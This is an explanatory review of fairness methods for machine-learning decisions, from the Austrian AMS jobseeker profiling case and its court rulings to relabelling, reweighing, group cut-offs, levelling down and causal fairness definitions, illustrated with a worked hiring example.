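| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Completed apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Less employment in the past four years | −0.74 |

The starting value of 52% is the chance for a young Austrian man with basic schooling, steady past employment and a favourable local labour market. An otherwise identical woman has a 49% chance, or 45% if she has care duties. The man's chance stays at 52% if he has care duties.

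People with a chance above 66% went into the high group. People with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days over two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. Among people with full records at the start of unemployment, 39% of men and 21% of women were in the high group. Forecasts for the high group were right 80% of the time for both sexes, and forecasts for the low group were right 85% of the time for men and 84% for women.

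If employers discriminate, days in work are a biased measure of ability. But AMS wanted to forecast people's chances of work, which discrimination lowers. Dropping sex from the formula might therefore have made the forecast less accurate and hidden a disadvantage that the service could have tried to offset.

The employment service in Flanders uses risk scores to contact the people at highest risk first, as *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) notes. A woman whom employers avoid would get help sooner. AMS instead planned to concentrate expensive training and job subsidies on the middle group. A lower score could therefore bring more help to a woman who would otherwise have been in the high group, but take help away from one near the bottom of the middle group. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* warns that such a policy could further punish women for their care duties.

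*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) illustrates the danger with a simplified model in which care duties are the only source of inequality between the sexes. In the model, Austrian-style targeting cuts long-term unemployment from 50% to 49% but widens the gender gap from 12 to 17 percentage points. The real effect is less certain because, in the published figures, about 74% of women and 58% of men would have started in the favoured middle group. AMS, the Austrian employment service, also said that outside providers would give the low group more intensive individual support.

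Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on whether the policy would have achieved its purpose. In *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, they worked out which group people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 would have been in, then compared those who got help with similar people who did not. Job subsidies and employment projects helped the low group more than the middle group. Training raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, but by a larger proportion in the low one. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which commissioned the study, had a stake in the debate, but the comparison addresses the right question. People in the middle group more often find work after getting help, but many would have found it anyway, so a forecast of who will find work can't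 show who benefits most from help.

The legal dispute was about data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, finding that it lacked a specific basis in law and amounted to automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. The highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that ruling and sent the case back.

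On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS again, because advisers had the final say and could override the model. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) adds that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS had to delete the system and its data before the ruling and does not plan to revive the project. The ruling did not settle whether marking jobseekers down for being women is sex discrimination.

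## Interventions that equalise decisions between groups

If the hiring firm stops trusting its old labels, it can aim for demographic parity, which means selecting male and female applicants at the same rate. It can do this by changing the training data or by setting a different cut-off for each sex.

### Relabelling and reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed removing the gap from the training data, so that any ordinary learning algorithm can then use them. In their relabelling method, which they call "massaging", the firm first trains a preliminary model on the old files and uses it to score everyone. It then changes the labels of the highest-scoring rejected women to "hired", and those of an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected". The number of swaps that closes the gap is

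M = gap × men × women ÷ everyone

which here is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 100. The files now show 400 hired men and 400 hired women, and the firm trains its real model on them. The total stays at 800 because Kamiran and Calders assume that places are limited.

*Pre-processing Algorithms*, part of an online textbook, describes relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. In the hiring files, it mitigates that bias only for the women. If the preliminary model ranks people by suitability, the 100 women it promotes are the ones the recruiters wrongly rejected. But relabelling also marks 100 hired men as rejected, and every man the firm hired was suitable. The preliminary model may not rank by suitability, since it was trained on the recruiters' decisions and may rank women higher if they resemble the people the recruiters liked.

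Closing the gap between one pair of groups can also widen the gap between another. Kamiran and Calders illustrate their method with ten job applicants, of whom four of the five men and two of the five women have a positive label. Changing one man's label to negative and one woman's to positive makes the rates equal. The man whose label changes was the only one of the four non-native applicants with a positive label.

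Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each file counts in training:

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The weight for each combination of sex and hiring outcome is the share of files it would make up if sex and hiring were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. Women are half of the applicants and the firm hired 40% of all applicants, so hired women would make up 20% of the files if the two were unrelated. They make up only 15%, so each gets a weight of 20 ÷ 15, or 1.33.

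| | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Rejected men | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| Hired women | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Rejected women | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Training now penalises a mistake about a hired woman more than a mistake about a hired man. The firm doesn't have to guess which rejections were wrong, but the 100 suitable women are still labelled as rejections. If a learning algorithm can't use weights, the firm can duplicate some files and delete others to get the same totals.

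Balancing the training data between groups does not guarantee that a model will give them positive decisions at equal rates. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on American census records of 48,842 people, where the label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary decision tree gave men a positive prediction 16.5 percentage points more often than women, and removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.7 points. Balancing the data by duplicating and deleting records, starting with borderline cases, still left a gap of 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

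### Separate cut-offs for men and women

A more direct method is to rank men and women separately and take the top 400 of each. Kamiran and Calders treat these separate cut-offs as the theoretical ideal. They still prefer to change the training data, because cut-offs require the firm to use each applicant's sex when it decides, which may expose it to legal claims.

Suppose the firm's model can rank new applicants by real suitability. The pool contains 500 suitable men and 400 suitable women, so with 800 places the firm has to turn away 100 suitable people.

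| Rule | Men chosen | Women chosen | Suitable men chosen | Suitable women chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old decisions, 800 places | 500 | 300 | 100% | 75% |
| Draw lots among suitable people, 800 places | 444 | 356 | 89% | 89% |
| Demographic parity, 800 places | 400 | 400 | 80% | 100% |
| Demographic parity, 1,000 places | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

Parity takes 100 places that the old decisions gave to suitable men and gives them to suitable women. A lottery that treated all suitable people alike would displace only 56 men. The other 44 lose their places because parity also compensates for the women's unequal training, which those men probably did nothing to cause.

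With 1,000 places, no suitable man loses out, but the firm runs out of suitable women and takes 100 women who lack the training. They may not be the same 100 who would have been suitable with equal training, because the firm can't tell from its files which of the 600 unsuitable women those are. Whether being chosen helps the women it takes depends largely on whether the firm then trains them, just as a loan helps only a borrower who can repay it.

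*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that choosing demographic parity implicitly assumes that whether a person deserves a benefit does not depend on the recorded label. That assumption is easy to accept for the 100 women the recruiters wrongly rejected, but harder to accept for the 100 who can't yet do the job.

### Choosing a condition

Conditional demographic parity lets the firm choose the condition on which people must match to be compared. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter and colleagues proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a minimum standard for statistical evidence in European discrimination cases involving automated systems. It compares a group's share of the rejected people with its share of the accepted people, within each category of the condition. Without a condition, women make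 up 58% of the people the hiring firm rejected and 38% of those it hired, so there is a disparity.

Adding a condition to the comparison can remove a gap between groups or reveal one. Suppose the applicants in the firm's old files had applied for technical and office jobs. Suppose also that a second firm hired men and women at the same overall rate, but more of its female applicants had a professional certificate.

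| | Men hired | Women hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First firm, everyone** | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 points |
| Technical jobs | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | none |
| Office jobs | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) | none |
| **Second firm, everyone** | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | none |
| With a certificate | 280 of 400 (70%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 10 points |
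| Without a certificate | 120 of 600 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 points |

The first firm still rejected 100 suitable women. Its hiring rates for men and women can match within each kind of job if the women who applied were, on average, better qualified than the men they competed with. Equal conditional rates therefore don't rule out prejudice.

Whether the kind of job excuses the overall gap depends on why so few women applied for technical work. They may have preferred office work, their schools may have taught them less mathematics, or the firm's recruiters may have steered them away. The table would look the same in all three cases, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about which reasons excuse the gap.

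Kamiran and Calders think an insurer may refuse more men than women if the men have had more accidents. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders suggest that education could also explain part of a gap. Conditioning on education is harder to justify than conditioning on accidents. Drivers are at least partly responsible for their accidents, but a person's education depends heavily on family and schools, so an employer that conditions on education accepts whatever inequality produced the differences in it.

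The condition also determines how much past inequality the hiring firm corrects. For example, conditioning on real suitability removes the half of the gap that comes from prejudice but leaves roughly the half that comes from differences in training.

Statistics are little help in choosing a condition. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* considers how strongly a candidate condition correlates with both the protected attribute and the label, but a prejudiced recruiter's interview ratings would also correlate with both. The paper acknowledges that its choices were arbitrary because they were made without experts to consult. Wachter and colleagues want courts to choose the condition case by case.

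### Moving scores part of the way

A firm may also want to correct only part of a gap without naming a condition. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, designed a method with a dial, θ, that runs from 0 (leave the scores alone) to 1 (give every group the same distribution of scores):

adjusted score = (1 − θ) × raw score + θ × common score

The common score depends on a person's rank within their own group. For a woman who scores higher than 90% of women, it is the average of her score and the score of a man who scores higher than 90% of men, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. Zehlike and colleagues proved that using this average achieves parity with the smallest total change to the scores, measured by squared differences. The method also never reorders people within a group.

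Their example is a college that admits the top half of its applicants. Groups A and B are the same size, and their score distributions have the same shape, but A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and B's from 0.5 to 1. At θ = 0 the scores are unchanged, so the college admits all of B and none of A. At θ = 1 everyone in A gains 0.25 and everyone in B loses 0.25, so the college admits the top half of each group. Everyone it admits from A then has a lower raw score than anyone it rejects from B.

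If the scores are spread evenly within each group, θ = 0.5 admits 25% of A and 75% of B. Under an American guideline, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In this example, θ must be about 0.89 to meet that threshold.

Zehlike and colleagues suggest a higher θ when there is reason to think the scores are biased, or when a decision shapes people's future, as in college admissions. They suggest a lower θ when a decision mainly rewards past performance, and tentatively include job applications here. That seems doubtful, since a job also shapes a person's prospects for years. A θ of around 0.5 might suit the hiring firm because prejudice caused half of its gap, but a real firm wouldn't know that share.

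Zehlike and colleagues tested the method on the admission test scores of 21,792 American law students. In a class of 500 chosen by raw scores, Black students' share of the places was less than a fifth of their share of the pool. At θ = 1, the two shares were about equal. A standard measure of ranking quality, which was calculated by treating the raw scores as correct, fell by at most 1.2%.

The method works poorly for small groups. At θ = 0 it should change nothing, yet 28% of the students in the adjusted top 600 had not been in the original top 600. Zehlike and colleagues advise against using it to fill only 10 to 100 places. They also warn that a high θ will lower the scores of a usually disadvantaged group if that group happens to score well.

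*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) extends the approach so that users can balance three fairness criteria. Some evidence from lending supports the general idea of matching distributions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a technique of this kind reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13%, and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy.

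### Tests under European legal concepts

Because European law lets an employer justify some gaps between groups, *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* measures each gap twice, once overall and once with a condition that stands for a possible justification. It compares models trained under a minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates with the original records and with unconstrained models.

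They predicted rearrest from records of 7,214 American defendants, high income from the same census data as Kamiran and Calders, and admission from 124,557 applications to American public law schools. The conditions were prior convictions, education and grades, respectively. In the table, 1 means parity and lower numbers mean larger gaps.

| Data and attribute | Comparison | Records | Unconstrained model | Constrained model |
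|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, race | Overall | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | By prior convictions | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Income, race | Overall | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| | By education | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Law school, race | Overall | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| | By grades | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Law school, sex | Overall | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The constraint narrowed all three overall racial gaps, but in the rearrest data it widened the gap among people with similar prior convictions. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* warns that pushing towards parity in such cases may cause reverse discrimination. This risk depends on whether prior convictions are a fair basis for comparison, which is doubtful if the police watched one group more closely.

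In the law school data, the constraint created a gap between the sexes where there had been almost none. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics With EU Non-discrimination Law* (Yousefi, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues, 2023), a short paper from the same project, also found that the constraint helped substantially where the training data were strongly biased and sometimes did harm elsewhere. Narla's tests of threshold adjustment had similar results.

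Accuracy on the income data fell from 80% to between 60% and 70%, below the 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. Kamiran and Calders kept about 84% accuracy on the same data while removing most of the gap between men and women, so much of the loss probably comes from the training method rather than from parity.

### Levelling down

Demographic parity does not specify the shared selection rate, so a firm can satisfy it by hiring nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that fairness methods often achieve parity by levelling down, or making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

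Developers usually want the most accurate model that satisfies their fairness metric. Changing decisions where the model is unsure reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such cases. The most accurate solution therefore turns some uncertain rejections in the worse-off group into acceptances, and some uncertain acceptances in the better-off group into rejections. Equalising the groups only by accepting more people from the worse-off group would mean overruling more confident predictions.

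Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical model that screens for lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can first flag more of the Black patients about whom the model is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients' cancers undetected without helping any Black patients.

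In one test, standard example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, narrowed gaps between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's results. The IBM example used reweighing. In an analysis of computer vision systems by Zietlow and colleagues, most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group. Developers can easily miss these drops because they often report only the size of the gap.

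However, a loss to the better-off group is not always levelling down. When the hiring firm has exactly 800 places, every place a man loses under parity goes to a woman. The lottery that gave the firm equalized odds, by contrast, took places from 84 men and gave places to only 32 women, leaving 52 empty.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach at least a certain selection rate, true positive rate or other standard. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help meet this requirement. On the census data, they raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, but a milder version, which raised women's rate only as far as ordinary parity would have, reduced it less. They used the training data to show how selection rates changed as the minimum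 rose, because results on new data were noisier. A minimum met in training may therefore not hold exactly in use.

For the hiring firm, full levelling up means choosing 500 men and 500 women, which takes 200 extra places. The milder version would keep the 500 men and choose 400 women. If the model ranks by suitability, these are exactly the 900 suitable people, but the firm still needs 100 extra places. Minimum standards are therefore easier to apply to cancer screening than to a fixed number of jobs, although extra screening also uses resources and can lead to unnecessary treatment.

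One possible defence of levelling down is that equality is valuable in itself. Philosophers have long objected that an outcome can hardly be better if it is better for nobody. Many egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, so a levelled-down outcome can be better in one respect but worse overall. Kuppler and colleagues, whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of prediction errors than others. That may justify reducing the worse-off group's errors, but it does little to justify adding errors for everyone else.

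A better defence is that levelling down can sometimes bring about change. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer could similarly withhold an accurate but unequal model until it worked for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this could be justified, but point out that a fairness constraint doesn't create pressure for change by itself. People have no reason to improve a model if they don't notice that it has become worse for one group.

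They also accept levelling down where an advantage is itself unjustified. A college that has spent lavishly on men's sports may be unable to afford the same for women, so it may have to cut the men's budget. Unjustified advantages are also a problem for minimum standards, which don't limit the gap above the minimum. A firm that chose 40% of women and 90% of men would meet a 40% minimum, even if the men's advantage came entirely from prejudice.

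## Interventions that model where the disparity came from

Whether men owe an advantage to prejudice is a question about causes, and selection rates alone don't settle it. Some interventions therefore start from an explicit assumption about causes, usually drawn as a causal graph. Each point in the graph is a fact about a person, and an arrow means that one fact influences another. In the hiring example, two routes lead from sex to the label:

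sex → training → suitability → recruiter's verdict

sex → recruiter's verdict

The first route accounts for the 100 women who would have been suitable with equal training, and the second accounts for the 100 suitable women the recruiters rejected. The firm removes an arrow by working out what the labels would have been without the influence that arrow represents.

Without the arrow from sex to the verdict, the recruiters would have hired all 900 suitable people. The firm has 800 places, so it would choose about 444 men and 356 women, as in the lottery among suitable people. If the firm also removed the arrow from sex to training, 500 women would have been suitable, and it would choose 400 men and 400 women.

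Those last totals match demographic parity, but the people selected may differ. Ranking women separately would pick the 400 who are suitable now. In the imagined world, 500 women are suitable, and treating them alike means choosing 80% of them, made up of 320 who can do the job now and 80 who could have done it with equal training.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

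P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←b] = y | X = x, A = a), for every decision y and group b

X stands for the person's features, and Ŷ[A←b] is the decision the model would have made if the person had belonged to group b. To find that decision, one first infers the person's background factors, which the protected attribute does not influence, from the available data. One then changes the attribute and recalculates every feature that depends on it, along with the decision.

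One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a person's taste for red equals their aggression, plus one point for members of that group. A member whose taste for red is 3 has an aggression of 2, and her taste would have been 2 in the other group. An insurer that prices by taste alone overcharges her. An insurer that also uses race can subtract the extra point and charge her only for her aggression, so here the insurer has to use race to be fair.

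The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only facts that the protected attribute does not influence, but there are often hardly any. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, they assumed that race and sex influenced both admission test scores and earlier grades. One of their models therefore predicted those two measures from race and sex, and used only the differences between the predicted and actual values to predict first-year grades. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables. They thought the first-year grades were biased too, so part of the extra error comes from departing from grades they distrusted.

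Counterfactual fairness is bias-transforming. If prejudiced employers keep women out of work and some of those women then default on loans, a model that predicts every default correctly violates counterfactual fairness. Hardt and colleagues had thought such a model could hardly be discriminatory.

### Accepting some paths

Removing every effect of a protected attribute can go too far. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex, where a diagnostic model should take sex into account. Path-specific fairness handles such cases by having the user mark each path from the attribute to the decision as acceptable or unacceptable. The decision must then stay the same, on average, when the attribute changes along the unacceptable paths only:

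E[D(Π, b) | W] = E[D | W], for every group b

Π is the set of unacceptable paths, D(Π, b) is the decision after changing the attribute to b along those paths, and W is whatever the user chooses to hold fixed about the person.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with college admissions. Race influences applicants' educational opportunities, which influence how well prepared they are. Both opportunities and preparation influence their test scores. A college might accept the effect of race that runs through preparation but reject the effect that runs directly from opportunities to test scores, because it may reflect access to coaching. To check a decision, the college recalculates an applicant's score using her actual preparation and the opportunities she would have had in another racial group.

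*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) points out that an arrow in a causal graph can be harmless in itself and still pass on an earlier injustice. For example, there is nothing unfair about training making people more suitable for a job, but if women's lack of training is unjust, their measured suitability reflects that injustice.

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues judge the overall gap acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicant's control. The graph does not show whether it was. A hiring firm ends up at 444 and 356 if it marks the path through training as acceptable, and at 400 and 400 if it marks that path as unacceptable.

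### A fictitious, desired world

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. Who counts as equal is a moral choice, and they argue that where society protects an attribute, people who differ only because of it should count as equal. They therefore base decisions on a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome.

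Nobody has data from that world, so the method approximates it by moving people to the same rank in another group. In data on American defendants, a non-white defendant with more prior offences than 90% of non-white defendants of the same age would be assigned the number of prior offences that exceeds the number for 90% of white defendants of that age. The method adjusts the severity of the charge in the same way and, in the training data, the label, which records whether the person reoffended. It then trains an ordinary model on the adjusted data, and adjusts each new person's features before the model makes a prediction.

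Counterfactual fairness changes a person's group but not how the world works. Bothmann and colleagues instead keep the person's group the same and change the world, so that, for example, being a woman has not affected a woman's training. Their method also gives the model new labels to predict, whereas counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it.

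Among the defendants, the predicted risk of reoffending fell by an average of 9.2 percentage points for non-white people and barely changed for white people. For one 63-year-old man, the adjustment reduced 23 prior offences to 15 and the predicted risk from 83% to 30%. But the prediction for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences also fell, from 94% to 53%, although the method left her data unchanged. The model trained on adjusted data gave prior offences only a third of their original weight. Removing the effects of ethnicity does not clearly explain why her record became so much less informative, so part of the change may be an artefact of the method. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and say that a real graph would be more complex.

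Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that fairness metrics do not conflict in the desired world. Base rates are equal there, which is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems, so a model can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together.

They tested two methods of adjustment on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. A model trained on the original data had a 19-point gap in selection rates and gaps of 16 and 18 points in error rates. After adjustment, no gap was larger than 2.5 points, and the models ranked applicants about as accurately as before. In a further test, a stricter parity constraint made models less accurate on the original data but more accurate on the adjusted data.

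The result depends on judging the models by labels that the method adjusted. A parity constraint would probably look more accurate on any test data with equal base rates, including data relabelled by Kamiran and Calders's method, so the result is weak evidence that the adjusted data resemble a fair world. The simulations by Leininger and colleagues are better evidence because they could generate the fair world and compare the adjusted data with it, although they also gave the method the correct graph. The largest gap was 1.3 points in the fair world and 3.6 points in the adjusted data.

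The researchers removed every path from race to the outcome, but they acknowledge that others would keep some. Those who would can revise the definition of the desired world to allow for it.

### Privilege scores

In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues use the same imagined world to measure how much a person gains or loses from a protected attribute. The score is

δ = (probability predicted in the real world) − (probability predicted in the fair world)

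In their fictional example, a bank rejects Amina's mortgage application because its model gives her a 30% chance of repaying. In a world without effects of gender, the prediction would be 97%, so her score is −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.90 to −0.55).

To find out where the loss comes from, they replace her features in the bank's real-world model with the adjusted values, one at a time and in every possible order, and average the changes. For example, a degree in science or technology is coded as 1 and any other degree as 0. Her actual value is 0, and her fair-world value is 0.6.

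| Source | Contribution to Amina's score |
|---|---|
| Degree outside science and technology | −0.25 |
| No leadership role at work | −0.12 |
| Not traced to either feature | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.67 |

The bank could argue that a person's career is a legitimate reason to expect a higher risk of default. That argument would not apply to the remaining 0.30, which may come from direct discrimination or from a path missing from the graph.

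Even more of the disparity is unexplained in the real results. Among 14,758 mortgage applications in Louisiana, non-white applicants had an average score of −0.25. The size of the loan, its purpose and the applicant's debts accounted for only about a quarter of that. The data didn't include credit history, for example, so attributing the rest to lenders' prejudice would require more evidence. Other things being equal, white applicants scored 0.22 higher than non-white ones in Louisiana, 0.10 higher in Wisconsin and 0.04 higher in New York County.

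In the analysis of law students' chances of passing the bar exam, Black students averaged −0.15, and about three quarters of this came through their law school admission test scores. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise those scores. That follows only if the scores themselves affect who passes. If they mostly reflect earlier schooling, coaching students for the admission test might raise their scores without helping them pass the bar.

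### Writing the bias into a program

A firm that knows how its records went wrong can build that knowledge into training without first adjusting the records. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) does this with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with some probability. Under one of its rules, applicants who can repay a loan will get it unless they face bias, and under another, people from a poor neighbourhood face bias 10% of the time.

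For the hiring firm, a neural network would estimate the probability s that an applicant is suitable. The program then converts s into the probability that the old recruiters hired the person:

P(hired) = s × (1 − n) + (1 − s) × p

Here n is the chance that the recruiters rejected a suitable applicant, and p is the chance that they hired an unsuitable one. In the example, n is 25% for women and zero for men, and p is zero for both. Training compares P(hired) with the labels and passes the error back through the formula to the network.

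Suppose again that a skills test shows who is suitable. The recruiters hired 75% of the women who would have passed it, so the network matches the labels only if it gives those women an s of 1. The firm then drops the formula and uses s as the score, whereas recalibration by group gave the same women a score of 0.75. The program doesn't describe the effects of unequal training, so it leaves them in place.

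Adriaensen and colleagues wrote templates for three kinds of bias, which they call label, measurement and historical bias. Label bias is prejudice in the recorded outcomes, as in the hiring example. Measurement bias occurs when features are distorted. For example, judging job stability by days worked counts against women who took maternity leave. Historical bias occurs when past discrimination has changed both the features and the true outcomes, for example by lowering people's incomes so that more of them actually default. In that case, if income affects repayment in the same way for everyone, a bank can train on the data as they are and correct only the incomes of new applicants.

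On artificial data with a known amount of bias, the method was nearly as accurate as a network trained on unbiased data, for all three kinds of bias. Relabelling and a post-processing method also narrowed the gap between groups but were less accurate. When part of the gap was legitimate, the method kept that part, while the other two removed it.

These tests gave the program the right probabilities. In one case where the true chance of bias was 30%, accuracy was highest when the program used that figure, and small errors in it lowered accuracy only slightly. But the program can't learn the probabilities from the biased labels while it trains the network, because many combinations of bias and suitability fit those labels equally well. To estimate them, the firm would have to pay a panel to reassess a sample of its old applicants.

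Adriaensen and colleagues also tested their program on records of 856 students. Earlier researchers had collected the students' real exam results, along with guesses from annotators they had primed to underrate boys. A network trained on the guesses with the program predicted the real results better than the other corrections did, but not as well as a network trained on the real results. The other corrections looked better when judged against the biased guesses, so a firm that checked its model only against its old records could pick the wrong method.

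### Whether anyone can check the graph

The hiring firm's labels fit more than one causal graph. If unequal training caused the whole 20-point gap, only 300 women were suitable, and removing the arrow from sex to the verdict changes nothing. If prejudice caused it, 500 women were suitable, and removing the arrow gives women 400 of the 800 places. So the same intervention can give women anywhere from 300 to 400 places, depending on how much of the gap is attributed to prejudice, which the files don't show.

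Experiments would help, but Kusner and colleagues say that the equations behind a counterfactual are generally unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional, and some of them have designed a method that enforces approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

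The damage from a wrong graph varies. In a simulation for *Privilege Scores*, leaving out one arrow roughly doubled the mean squared error of one estimation method and raised another's by about 40%. Real graphs could easily be wrong in more than one place.

The objection is serious, but it also applies to methods without graphs. A firm that aims for demographic parity acts as though the whole gap should be removed, and one that aims for equalized odds acts as though its labels were correct. A graph at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it.

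### Sex and race as causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to how causal graphs represent sex. These graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that one could change any one causal mechanism while leaving the others as they are. An arrow from sex to department choice therefore implies that sex is a trait people have on their own, which then produces social effects outside them.

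Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this misunderstands what a social group is. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what being a woman means in a society, and that meaning distinguishes sex discrimination from an arbitrary dislike of some physical feature. If so, a world in which sex had no effect on training, work or expectations would lack the category "woman" as people now know it, rather than contain the same women treated better. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social group, which people could use to argue about which treatment of the group is wrong.

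*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related worry that counterfactual fairness tacitly assumes a person's other properties could stay the same when the protected category changes.

In 2017 Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating sex and race as causes. They described a change in such an attribute as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Researchers can, for example, put different names on identical job applications. This defence works well for the arrow from sex to the recruiter's verdict, because a recruiter reacts to what is on the page. It is weaker for the arrow from sex to training, which stands for years of upbringing and schooling that no experiment could swap. ProbLog4Fairness largely avoids the problem when only the labels are biased, because it requires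 information about how often recruiters rejected suitable women, not about what those women would have been like as men.

### Policies that everyone might reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal definitions of fairness can defeat the purposes of the people who adopt them. They consider decision-makers who all want a college to admit students likely to graduate, but who place different weights on diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they would all prefer the same feasible alternative. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, policies that satisfy path-specific fairness are dominated in this way for almost every possible applicant pool. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, each causal definition tested led to fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have had.

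In that simulation, counterfactual fairness even required the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Each applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance over all the test scores they might have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the best chance, none of the chances being averaged is higher than her own, so the average can equal hers only if they all do. The same reasoning then applies to everyone else.

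For the hiring firm, an equal lottery among all 2,000 applicants would select 400 men and 400 women, but only 360 of those 800 people would be suitable. Ranking men and women separately would also select 400 of each, and all 800 would be suitable.

The lottery result depends on how uncertain the counterfactual is. If changing an applicant's race would shift the score by a fixed amount, the college can use separate cut-offs that differ by that amount. The method of Bothmann and colleagues should also avoid the lottery, because it gives each person a single counterfactual score, the score at the same rank in another group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect effects this predictable to be rare in practice.

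Nilforoshan and colleagues' broader result applies only to people who judge a policy by whom it admits. Someone who thinks it is inherently wrong for race to influence a decision through a biased test might tolerate fewer graduates to prevent that. The problem is also not limited to causal definitions, since they proved a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

### Overlap with demographic parity

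A last objection is that causal modelling adds little. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity needs only a trivial change to satisfy counterfactual fairness. On several data sets, they found that two simple methods that kept people's order within each group were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

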